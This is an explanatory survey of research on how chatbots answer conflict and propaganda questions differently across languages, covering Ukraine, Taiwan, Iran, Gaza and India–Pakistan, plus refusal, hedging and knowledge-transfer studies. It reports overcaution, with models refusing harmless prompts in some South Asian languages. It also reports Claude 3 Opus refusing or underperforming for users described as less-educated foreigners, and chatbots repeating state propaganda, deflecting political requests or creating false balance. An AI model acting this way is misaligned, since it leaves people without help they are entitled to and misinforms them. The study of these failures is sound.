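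A small rerun on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, showed the same pattern. GPT-4 denied strikes less often than GPT-3.5 and gave fewer exact figures. Steinert and Kazenwadel call this evidence tentative, and no replication on a current model appears to have been published. They also tested the models' stored knowledge, whereas a chatbot today will often search the web to answer a question like this and may find a report on the right strike. The 34% is therefore best read as a historical result. It shows that a model can learn two versions of the same events, but it doesn't measure how much the versions differ in today's chatbots.

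### Russian claims about Ukraine

Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as information warriors?*, tested three chatbots that could search the web. They wrote 28 questions about claims that the Russian government has spread about its war in Ukraine, such as whether Ukraine had made up the massacre of civilians in Bucha. For each question, they agreed on the correct answer and found an authoritative source for it. They asked the chatbots the questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, in October 2023 and again in May 2024. The table shows the percentage of answers that fully matched the researchers' own, in 2023 and then in 2024.

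| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Bard, then Gemini) | 64 → 75 | 96 → 61 | 56 → 25 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 46 → 64 | 64 → 54 | 46 → 57 |
| Perplexity | 61 → 96 | 64 → 89 | 4 → 82 |

All three chatbots improved in English from 2023 to 2024, but only Perplexity improved in all three languages. In 2023, every chatbot did at least as well in Ukrainian as in English, and Bard did much better in Ukrainian. By 2024, all three did best in English.

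Perplexity's 4% in Russian has a simple explanation. In 2023 it could not write Russian reliably, and 86% of its Russian responses were non-answers.

Google's decline is harder to explain. Between the two rounds, the company replaced Bard with Gemini, which runs on a different model. In Ukrainian, Google's score fell by 35 points, 21 of which correspond to questions that Gemini did not answer but Bard had. In Russian, the score fell by 31 points, but non-answers rose by only 8 points, so most of the decline came from answers that were wrong or only partly right. Gemini often wrote in Russian that no definite answer was possible, including when asked whether the Azov regiment, a Ukrainian military unit, consists entirely of Nazis, a claim Bard had rejected.

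When Gemini mentioned the Russian government's version of events in 2024, it called that version false or unsupported every time in Ukrainian, 75% of the time in English and 44% of the time in Russian. People who read Russian, many of whom live in Ukraine, were therefore the most likely to see a claim without the correction.

In a companion paper, *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh and colleagues found that outlets directly tied to the Russian government made up less than 1% of the sources behind Perplexity's answers, so the false answers did not necessarily come from Russian state media. The researchers suggest that a model may take a false claim from an article that debunks it, leave out the debunking and attribute the claim to a reputable outlet.

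The scores in the table are rough. Each of the 28 questions counts for 3.6 points, and the comparison over time used only one answer to each. *Stochastic lies* asked each question four times and found that in some cases the accuracy of a chatbot's answers varied by more than 50% between runs. Copilot's 10-point drop in Ukrainian could therefore easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain Gemini's 35-point drop.

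These chatbots have changed a great deal since 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to which one to use now. They still matter because they show that a new release can improve in English while getting worse in the languages of the people living through the war.

### Chinese claims in English and Mandarin

The most recent comparison comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a database of false claims. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots in July 2026 on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. Five were about Taiwan, and five were about the West, including the war in Iran.

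They asked about each claim in three ways. One question was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one was the kind a propagandist might use to get a chatbot to write false content. The main results cover only the first two, which are closer to ordinary use. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers.

One claim was that millions of people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. This is false, and there is no real dispute about it. When asked about it neutrally in English, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of such a petition. When asked the same question in Mandarin, it answered yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

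The overall gap is less certain than that example. Eleven chatbots, ten claims and two questions make 220 answers in each language, so the chatbots repeated a false claim about 53 times in English and 73 times in Mandarin. If each answer were independent of the others, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 220 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 220) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

If language made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least 9 points about four times in a hundred.

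But the answers are not independent, because each claim accounts for 22 of the answers in each language. If journalists have debunked a claim thoroughly in English and hardly at all in Mandarin, most of the chatbots will show the same gap on it. Using the same claims in both languages removes the effect of some claims being harder than others, but the gap could still have been much larger, or absent, with a different ten claims.

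The results by topic also suggest a slightly smaller gap between Mandarin and English. In Mandarin, the chatbots repeated 38% of the claims about Taiwan and 25% of those about the West. With five claims of each kind, the overall Mandarin figure should be 31.5%, and rounding cannot raise it to 33%. Using 31.5%, the difference from English is about 1.8 standard errors.

Eight of the chatbots did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. If each chatbot were equally likely to do worse in either language, at least eight of the 11 would do worse in Mandarin about one time in nine. The results are much too uncertain to rank individual chatbots. Meta AI had the largest relative gap, but its count rose only from two answers out of 20 in English (10%) to five in Mandarin (25%). The count for DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot in the test, rose from six to ten.

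It is also unclear which models some of these chatbots were using. The methodology lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were already old by July 2026, so either the list is out of date or part of the test used outdated models.

Lin and Blachez also counted stock phrases from Chinese officials and state media, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", and found them in 7% of the English answers and 18% of the Mandarin ones. This is stronger evidence of a language difference. By the same calculation, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, though it too rests on only ten claims. The phrases express one side's position in a political dispute, so they are not false in the way the petition is, but an answer that uses them without saying whose position it is has taken a side.

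Lin and Blachez attribute both differences to the sources available in Mandarin, where state-sponsored content dominates. This only partly explains the claims about Taiwan. The chatbots repeated them in 33% of English answers, compared with 15% for claims about the West, so switching to Mandarin made less difference for Taiwan than for the West. Lin and Blachez say this is likely because few international outlets report Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap. Asking in English therefore offers little protection where reliable English reports do not exist.

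### An earlier audit in seven languages

People often compare these results with those of an earlier, larger study by NewsGuard, *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025). In that study, ten chatbots had failure rates of 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. The two studies count different things, so their figures do not show that the failure rate in Chinese fell from 51% to 33% in a year and a half.

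The July 2026 rates include only answers that repeated a false claim. The 2025 release does not define failure, but its rates seem to combine false answers with non-answers. It reports that DeepSeek "failed to provide accurate information" 83% of the time in an earlier test, and that wording also covers declining to answer. A language could therefore have a high failure rate in the 2025 release because chatbots repeated more propaganda in that language or because they more often gave no answer.

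The 2025 rates probably also include answers to the propagandist's questions, which the main 2026 results leave out. Percentages such as 34.33% fit a total of 300 answers per language, which is how many there would be if ten chatbots were asked about ten claims using all three kinds of question. Agreeing to write propaganda on request is a real fault in a chatbot, but an ordinary user would not run into it.

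Chatbots did worst in Russian and Chinese, and better in French and Italian than in English. The amount of text in each language doesn't seem to explain this order, since English has by far the most. The order fits NewsGuard's explanation that false claims are most successful where state media dominate. However, NewsGuard has a commercial interest in such findings, since in the same release it offers AI companies licences to its data as a way to make their chatbots more reliable.

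### Chatbots that rejected foreign propaganda

A month after the Mandarin audit, the American public broadcaster NPR published a test with a more reassuring result, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. Each chatbot was asked a neutral question about each story and another that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

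One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots pointed out the mistake. The chatbots in the false-premise test by Suzgun and colleagues did much worse, perhaps because that test altered small details that no fact-checker would have written about. Pro-Russian outlets had spread the monastery story widely, so a search was likely to turn up corrections.

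NPR asked all its questions in English, so its result is not evidence against a language gap. The result is also consistent with the July audit, since debunking three-quarters of the stories means failing to debunk about a quarter, close to the 24% that Lin and Blachez found in English. NPR marked more strictly because it also counted muddled answers as failures. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed it.

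Unlike the other tests, NPR's compared chatbots with search engines, which people would probably use if they had no chatbot. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either, and Bing's failed most of the time. A chatbot can therefore repeat false claims in a quarter of its answers and still be better than the likely alternative, at least in English. It is unknown whether this holds in Mandarin or Russian.

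Chatbots that search the web can also find a correction in one language and relay it in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that the only debunking of some conspiracy theories was in Turkish, and that chatbots had found it and summarised it in English.

### Gaza and the India–Pakistan fighting

Researchers have also audited chatbot answers about two later conflicts, though neither audit quantifies the language gap. Ram's *The Bias in the Machine* compared three chatbots on politically sensitive questions about the war in Gaza, asked in Hebrew from Israel, in Arabic from Lebanon and Israel, and in English from the United Kingdom. It found notable differences in the facts, the attribution of responsibility and the choice of sources. The chatbots also tended to rely heavily on official state institutions, even when those institutions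 were spreading disputed or misleading claims.

The public summary gives no numbers, so the size of these differences is unknown. Language and location also mostly changed together. An answer in Hebrew from Israel may differ from one in English from Britain because of the prompt language, because the search engine ranks local pages higher, or both. Only the Arabic questions came from two places. Comparing Hebrew and Arabic answers from within Israel would isolate the effect of language, and comparing the two sets of Arabic answers would isolate the effect of location.

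The user's location may well affect how a chatbot describes a war. Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* describes a study in which ChatGPT framed Israel's conduct in Gaza differently when the same prompts came from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. But the study is weak evidence because it comes from Whitebox, a company whose business is tracking how brands and countries appear in AI answers.

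When fighting broke out between India and Pakistan in May 2025, false reports spread within hours. Qureshi and Patel (2025), in *When Lies Outpace Truth*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for Bytes for All, a human-rights organisation in Pakistan. They asked about made-up and satirical stories as an ordinary user might, for instance whether India had captured Pakistani pilots. They concluded that false material can overwhelm AI systems during such events and lead them to wrong or biased verdicts. The published summary does not include the number of questions, the number of wrong answers or the languages used.

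Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, misidentified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani air base. Grok also said a burning building in Nepal probably showed Pakistan's response to Indian strikes. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* reports that Grok could not keep up with events during the four-day conflict and verified some claims only days after they first appeared.

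These cases show that chatbots made false statements during a fast-moving conflict, but not whether someone asking in Urdu or Hindi got worse answers than someone asking in English. Millions of people in both countries could have asked in English or in one of the other two languages.

### False balance and real disputes

For some questions in these audits, the correct answer is uncertain. In *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh and colleagues asked chatbots how many Russian soldiers had died between the full-scale invasion of February 2022 and August 2023. They accepted any figure from 120,000, an estimate by American officials, to 240,000, an estimate by Ukrainian officials. The chatbots' answers ranged from 34,000 to 300,000. Nobody outside the Russian government could have given an exact number, and perhaps nobody inside it. A single confident figure is therefore a fault here in any language,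 even if it falls within the accepted range. A better answer would give the range and say who made each estimate.

The massacre in Bucha is different, because the evidence that Russian troops killed civilians there is overwhelming. The Russian government's denial does not make the facts uncertain, so an answer that gives the denial the same weight as the evidence creates a false balance. In *Stochastic lies*, all three chatbots consistently rejected the claim that Ukraine had made up the massacre, but Bard created a false balance on another claim by treating the accusation that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region as a matter for debate.

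A settled matter and an open dispute can look alike, because the parties contradict one another in both. The evidence distinguishes them, but a chatbot may find different evidence in each language. If it finds the forensic reports on Bucha in English and mostly official denials in Russian, it may present the matter as settled in English and as an open dispute in Russian. The doubts Gemini expressed in Russian about the Azov regiment may have arisen this way.

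Some apparent errors are also disagreements about what "the war" means. Makhortykh and colleagues expected chatbots to date its start to 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and marked an answer that mentioned only 2022 as false. Many people who ask when the war began mean the full-scale invasion, and for them 2022 is the right answer. If speakers of one language use "the war" in that sense more often, a chatbot that follows their usage would score lower in that language without misinforming anyone.

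Researchers have begun to test newer models directly for false balance. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations with 90 conversations designed to bring out faults such as treating unequal atrocities as equivalent or denying a genocide. Running the same conversations in the languages of both sides would show whether a model presents the same claims as fact, and the same ones as disputed, in each language.

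When a chatbot's answers in two languages include different facts, the difference is hard to score because every sentence in both answers may be true. A reader can find the omissions only by comparing the two answers, which requires knowing both languages. For example, the Hebrew answers about airstrikes left out children, and ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that several models' Persian answers left out the current war in Iran.

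## When does a chatbot refuse, hedge or give outdated answers in one language only?

Refusals, needless hedges and outdated answers can leave people uninformed in one language but not in another, and a single accuracy score can hide the difference.

Suppose researchers ask a chatbot 100 parallel questions in each of two languages, A and B.

| Language | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy on attempted questions |
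|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 9 | 5 | 86 / 95 = 90.5% |
| B | 63 | 7 | 30 | 63 / 70 = 90.0% |

The chatbot is almost equally accurate in both languages on the questions it attempts, but people who ask in B get 23 fewer right answers. They also get two fewer wrong answers, so the chatbot misleads them slightly less often. The other common score, accuracy on all 100 questions, shows the 23-point gap but counts refusals as errors, which makes the chatbot seem to give many more false answers in B.

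Which language serves people better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer counts as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −*c*, language A scores 86 − 9*c* and language B scores 63 − 7*c*. B therefore scores higher only if a wrong answer does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for a question about landmines, but is unlikely for one about a clinic's opening hours.

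The counts also don't show whether the refusals were sensible. If the chatbot would have answered most of the 30 refused questions wrongly, it was right to refuse, and the underlying problem is gaps in its information. But if it would have answered 27 correctly, it withheld 27 useful answers to avoid three errors.

### Refusing to judge a claim

In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages that professional fact-checkers had rated. The models had to label each claim true, false or "no verdict", using only stored knowledge. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims, so the accuracy figure must cover only the 57% it judged. Combining the two published rates for each model gives the share of all claims it got right and wrong.

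| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 15.2% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.9% | 25.5% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 32.4% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.6% | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.8% | 29.5% | 36.7% |

GPT-4o made by far the fewest errors, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled many more claims correctly. Mixtral often refused to answer and was wrong on almost half of the claims it did judge.

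The no-verdict rates also varied between languages, but Saju and colleagues published them only in a chart, without giving the numbers. They do give GPT-3.5 Turbo's error rates by language. It was wrong on 49.9% of the Serbian claims it judged, 46% of the Arabic and 41.9% of the Polish, compared with 17.1% of the German and 12.5% of the Dutch. The amount of text in each language does not explain this order, because Joshi and colleagues put Arabic in their highest resource class, above Dutch.

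However, each language's claims came from its own fact-checkers, who chose different things to check, so the questions were not parallel across languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 41.2% of claims worded as facts wrong, compared with 21.3% of claims worded as opinions, so a language with more claims worded as facts would look harder. In a regression that controlled for several such features, Arabic, Italian and Polish claims were still harder than English ones. All five models are now old, and a current chatbot could look up many of these claims.

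### Refusing harmless questions

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, wrote 500 prompts in English and had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages. They then tested ten models on every prompt in every language. Most of the prompts touched on caste, religion, politics or health rumours, but 125 were harmless controls that a model should not refuse, such as a question about the capital of the Indian state of Kerala.

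The models refused roughly 4–9% of the harmless prompts overall, but some refused far more in certain languages. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi (77 of 125) and 30.4% in Bengali. Qwen1.5-7B refused 33.6% in Hindi, which has more digital text than the other 11 languages. Those two models are small and old, but the larger and newer Llama 4 refused 23.2% in Telugu, compared with only 12.2% of all prompts, harmful ones included, across all languages. Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini refused the fewest harmless prompts.

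An LLM judge, GPT-4o, also labelled some answers "ambiguous", meaning vague, contradictory or incomplete. Odia, a language of eastern India, had some of the highest rates of ambiguous answers, at 53.8% for Qwen1.5-7B, 38.2% for Cohere's Command A and 35.4% for Llama 3.3. Human annotators noted hedging or uncertain wording in 80% of ambiguous cases.

Some of that ambiguity may come from the test itself. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri capped each answer at 200 tokens, the word fragments models process. Models often need more tokens for a sentence in an Indian script than for the same sentence in English, so the cap may have cut some answers short. In one published example, the judge marked an answer in Kannada as ambiguous because it was incomplete. The judge's labels also agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest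 in Nepali, at 0.57.

### Persian answers during the Iran war

ADL's *Lost in Translation* provides the clearest example of outdated answers in one language. The test ran between 9 and 30 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. ADL asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 questions about the war and about antisemitism, ten times each in English and ten times in Persian.

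Some of the differences were factual. One question was whether Americans were dying for Israel "in the war with Iran". The English answers named the military operation, gave the date it began and reported 13 American deaths as of 19 March. Some Persian answers described what the United States would probably do if a war broke out, although the question had mentioned the war. ADL attributes these answers to Gemini in its summary and to Claude in its appendix, so it is unclear which chatbot gave them.

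Claude also answered in Persian that there was officially no direct war between the United States and Iran. On another attempt, also in Persian, it gave the date of the attack and reported seven American deaths. A person in Tehran could therefore, by chance, get either a current answer or one based on information from before the war.

ADL extracted nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. But links in English answers were not always much help, because Grok cited ordinary accounts on X, including one run by a *Star Trek* fan, alongside news organisations.

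Other differences were matters of interpretation. When ADL asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, nearly all of Gemini's English answers acknowledged that it does, but its Persian answers rarely did. One Persian answer said only that many observers find the line between criticism of Israel and antisemitic tropes in Iranian state media "sometimes blurred".

Another question used a Persian adjective meaning "Jewlike", a common insult in the language. Gemini called the word antisemitic in its English answers, but in Persian it mostly discussed national interests and strategy. ADL suggests that people writing in Persian use the word far more often than they criticise it, and that a model trained on their text does the same.

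ADL, an advocacy group, says it judged the answers by a Western framework. Someone could disagree with ADL about how a chatbot should respond to a loaded word and still accept that an answer denying an ongoing war is wrong. The factual findings are therefore stronger evidence of unreliability than the interpretive ones.

ADL phrased its test questions as a user who had encountered conspiracy theories might, and included derogatory terms, so the results may not apply to a neutral question about where to shelter. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked only 20 randomly chosen translations and some of those ADL quotes. ADL also doesn't report how many of the Persian answers missed the war.

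The size of the test is uncertain. Eight prompts, four chatbots, two languages and ten repetitions make 640 answers, but ADL counts 800. Ten prompts would give 800, and one of ADL's tables refers to a "Prompt 10". The quoted answers show that the failure happened, but not how often.

### How readers take a hedge

ADL compared hedges in Persian with hedges in English by reading translations, but speakers of different languages may give the same hedge different weight. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested this in five languages. They prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and include an expression of confidence, such as "I think" or "It's definitely".

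The models partly followed each language's habits for expressing certainty. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty were weak ones like "I think", compared with about 4% in English. In Mandarin, 80% were strong. When GPT-4o sounded certain, it was also wrong more often in other languages than in English.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages and showed them the openings of answers to hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up themselves. The chance that a reader would rely on a confident answer that was wrong is the share of participants who relied on confident wording multiplied by GPT-4o's error rate when it used such wording.

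| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Readers who relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Chance of relying on a wrong confident answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Japanese readers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers often hedge out of habit, so a hedge is a weaker sign that the speaker is unsure. A chatbot that added the same number of warnings in every language would therefore not make people equally careful.

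The multiplication gives only a rough estimate, because it combines errors on exam questions with people's choices about geography questions. The researchers also made the models express confidence, which chatbots rarely do unprompted. They found that people rely on plain answers even more than on confident ones. They tested no low-resource languages, so the study doesn't show how Pashto or Amharic speakers interpret a hedge.

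### Political questions

*The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) reports that in 2023 Google's chatbot Bard often refused questions about Vladimir Putin when users asked in Russian. These refusals depended on language as well as topic. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October that year, Bard stopped answering any question about Israel or Palestine, apparently in every language. VentureBeat reported that it would not even answer "where is Israel?"

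Counting refusals can also miss many unhelpful answers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese-developed models, in both English and Chinese, for help with political activities such as organising a lawful petition. When the models did not help in English, they usually refused outright. In Chinese, 23% of answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English. The models directed the user to official channels, for example, or qualified their advice so heavily that it was of little use.

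An audit that counted only outright refusals would make these models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. When the researchers counted only refusals, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting deflections as well narrowed that difference between the languages but did not eliminate it.

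*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models that take both images and text, some of them Chinese. Several refused more often in English than in Chinese, and the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese. But all nine framed their answers more in line with the Chinese state's position when prompted in Chinese, by 3 to 26 percentage points, so fewer refusals in a language do not necessarily mean better information for the people who use it.

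### Four possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a chatbot might refuse, hedge or give outdated answers in only one language. Each should produce a different pattern in the answers.

| Possible cause | What the answers should look like |
|---|---|
| Safety training mostly in English | Outside English, the model refuses harmless questions that it could answer, and answers harmful ones that it should refuse. |
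| Weaker knowledge | Refusals are concentrated on questions that the model would get wrong. |
| Search not triggered | Answers lack links and recent events, and a second attempt or an instruction to search may fix them. |
| Deliberate policy | Refusals follow a topic closely, often in identical words, even when the facts are easy to find. |

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, using examples and ratings from people. If most of these are in English, a model may not learn to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones as well in other languages. IndicSafe's results fit this explanation, since some models both refused harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. A model that was only more cautious would refuse more of both. But Pattnayak and Chowdhuri didn't examine the training data, and a model that barely understands Punjabi could make both mistakes regardless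 of its safety training.

There is better evidence that a model can refuse questions it is able to answer correctly. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, all in English. They changed only the short biography of the user placed before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all released by early 2024. The results can seem more recent than they are because MIT News publicised them only in February 2026.

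Claude 3 Opus refused 3.6% of the questions when it was given no user biography and 10.9% when the biography described a foreigner with little education and weak English. It refused only 3.8% for well-educated foreigners and 3.0% for less-educated Americans, so the rise came from the combination. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise. Claude told one less-educated foreign user that a question about when ovulation occurs was a personal medical matter for a doctor, though it answered correctly for other users.

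Accuracy fell more widely, with all three models getting significantly fewer of the misconception questions right when the biography suggested a non-native speaker. Country of origin alone mattered less. Among well-educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians but not for Chinese users, and the other two models showed essentially no difference between countries. In a comparison of closely matched biographies, Claude's score on the science questions fell from 95.6% with no biography to 69.3% with a biography of a less-educated Iranian.

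The study does not show what happens when people ask in Persian or Russian. Many of the biographies were caricatures, with lines such as "I speak English but not fancy, yes?", and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. But refugees and migrants often write to chatbots in imperfect English, and some chatbots now remember personal details from earlier conversations. Since Claude gave other users the right answers, a lack of knowledge can't explain its extra refusals. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training made the model less likely to answer people it might misinform.

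Other refusals probably occur because the model lacks the relevant facts. When Saju and colleagues tested claims made between August 2024 and February 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs, GPT-4o's no-verdict rate rose from 43.0% to 51.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 16.6% to 34.7%. Models should similarly decline more often in languages in which they have learned fewer facts. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) compared chatbots' judgements of political claims in English, Russian and Ukrainian, and found that Bing Chat answered less often in the lower-resource language.

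Researchers use the term "abstention" for a model declining to answer because its confidence is low or because an answer would be inappropriate. Abstention is useful if the model's confidence is low on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Research on abstention across languages is recent, and *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) credits a 2024 paper with the first study.

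*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested abstention in English, French and Greek with maths problems, some of which had no solution. When the prompt warned that a problem might be unsolvable, the multilingual models identified the unsolvable ones about equally often in all three languages. But they also rejected more solvable problems in French than in English, and more still in Greek. The extra abstentions therefore withheld answers without catching more unsolvable problems.

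On maths problems, models adapted to French or Greek declined to answer most often in that language, both when they should have and when they should not have. More training in a language may make a model decline more often in it without improving how well it separates problems it can solve from those it can't. Maths problems require little knowledge of the world, so the result may not hold for questions about news.

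One proposed remedy is to let a model use several languages to decide whether to answer. In *CausalAbstain* (2025), the model comments on its own draft answer in several languages. The method ignores comments that it estimates should not affect the decision, and takes a vote across languages. The vote limits the effect of a poor comment in a language the model handles badly.

The war began after developers had trained these models, so any chatbot that described the attack must have got the news from a search or some other outside source. Weaker training knowledge in Persian therefore can't explain the Persian answers that left out the war. Claude described the attack in one Persian answer but not in others, which suggests that it could use the news in Persian but did not always search for it. ChatGPT's Persian answers contained no links, which fits the same explanation.

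That the chatbots did not search in Persian can only be inferred, because ADL did not record whether they searched, and its method of copying Claude's answers removed any links. A chatbot might also have searched in Persian and found only old pages. ADL says the cause is unclear. If the questions were repeated with an explicit instruction to search and the Persian answers then mentioned the war, the chatbot had probably not been searching before. In the American election test by de la Fuente and colleagues, answers without links were also much less complete, especially in Spanish.

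When a chatbot blocks a whole topic, as Bard did with Israel, the most plausible explanation is deliberate policy, since any model has enough information to say where Israel is. The form of a refusal can help identify such cases. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They distinguished two kinds of refusal. Error messages and identical stock replies probably come from a filter around the model, while refusals that the model words differently each time probably come from its training. But some of the refusals with varied wording only meant that the model had no information about the person. About 3.3% of all responses were refusals of either kind.

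Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models, in Chinese, to classify the political requests instead of carrying them out. Three models classified every request, and they correctly labelled 95.2% of the critical but non-mobilising ones. In the English version of the experiment, the Chinese models had refused 42% of these requests. The refusals therefore did not come from a failure to distinguish criticism from organising. The researchers could not determine whether the refusals came from caution about Chinese regulations, general safety training or the training data.

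Alice, an assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, shows an even sharper contrast between languages. A researcher writing in the Kyiv Independent asked six AI models about seven well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine. Alice refused 86% of the questions in English and endorsed the Kremlin's claims in 86% of its Russian answers. Both figures match six questions out of seven. The researcher interprets this as Alice withholding answers from foreigners while giving Russian speakers disinformation. But Yandex makes Alice mainly for Russian speakers, so it may have refused some of the English questions because it handles English poorly. Asking Alice a few harmless questions in English would show whether it refuses those too.

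## How does the amount of text in a language limit what a model knows in it?

A language model can reliably recall a fact only if its training data mention it often enough. If text in the user's language rarely mentions the fact, the model has to transfer it from another language, and it often fails to. Researchers disagree about why. Some find that most facts never transfer between languages, while others find that facts do transfer but that the model then recalls them less consistently.

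Both groups study stored knowledge, which in a crisis covers background facts, such as which river runs through a town or what an armed group's initials stand for.

### How a fact can stay in one language

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham et al., 2025) gives the example of Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. German web pages mention this often, so a model trained on them learns to predict Meister's name after German text about who dubs Pitt. That training does not directly teach the model to give the name when asked in Hebrew. To answer in Hebrew, it has to connect the question to what it learned in German, recall the name and spell it in Hebrew letters.

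*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies which argue that a model converts a question into an internal form close to English, finds the answer there and converts it back. The model can fail at any of these steps. One study blames wrong answers on the conversion back, and another blames both conversions.

### Facts found in only one Wikipedia

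Goldman and colleagues built a test called ECLeKTic to measure how well models transfer knowledge from one language to another. They took Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023 and had at least 100 views that year. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article, software translated them into the other 11 languages, and people checked both steps. This produced 384 questions, each in 12 languages. The language of the article is the question's source language, and the other 11 are its target languages. Models have to answer without searching the web.

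The test assumes that if only one language has an article about a fact, that fact is common on the web in that language and rare in the others, which is only roughly true. The 12 languages include Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian, but none with as little text as Somali or Amharic.

Goldman and colleagues calculate two scores:

overall success = answers right in both source and target language / all answers

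transfer score = answers right in both source and target language / answers right in the source language

Of the eight models tested in early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. Its transfer score was similar, 67.8%, on a second set of questions from more popular articles, so the obscurity of the topics doesn't explain the losses.

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) ran ECLeKTic on 20 newer model configurations, asking each question ten times in each language. The table shows some of their results. Its source-language figures are the sum of the published accuracy in the target languages and the published gap.

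| Model | Right in source language | Right in target languages | Gap (points) | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5% | 60.5% | 8.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 45.2% | 10.3 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8% | 44.1% | 8.7 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.9% | 44.5% | 6.4 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28.1% | 22.6% | 5.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 2.4 | 82.2 |
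| Gemma 3 1B | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8 | 48.2 |

Changing the language accounts for only a minority of the wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash missed almost a third of the questions in the article's own language, and its accuracy fell by another 8 percentage points when the language changed. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about 44% in the article's language, and its accuracy fell by another 10 points.

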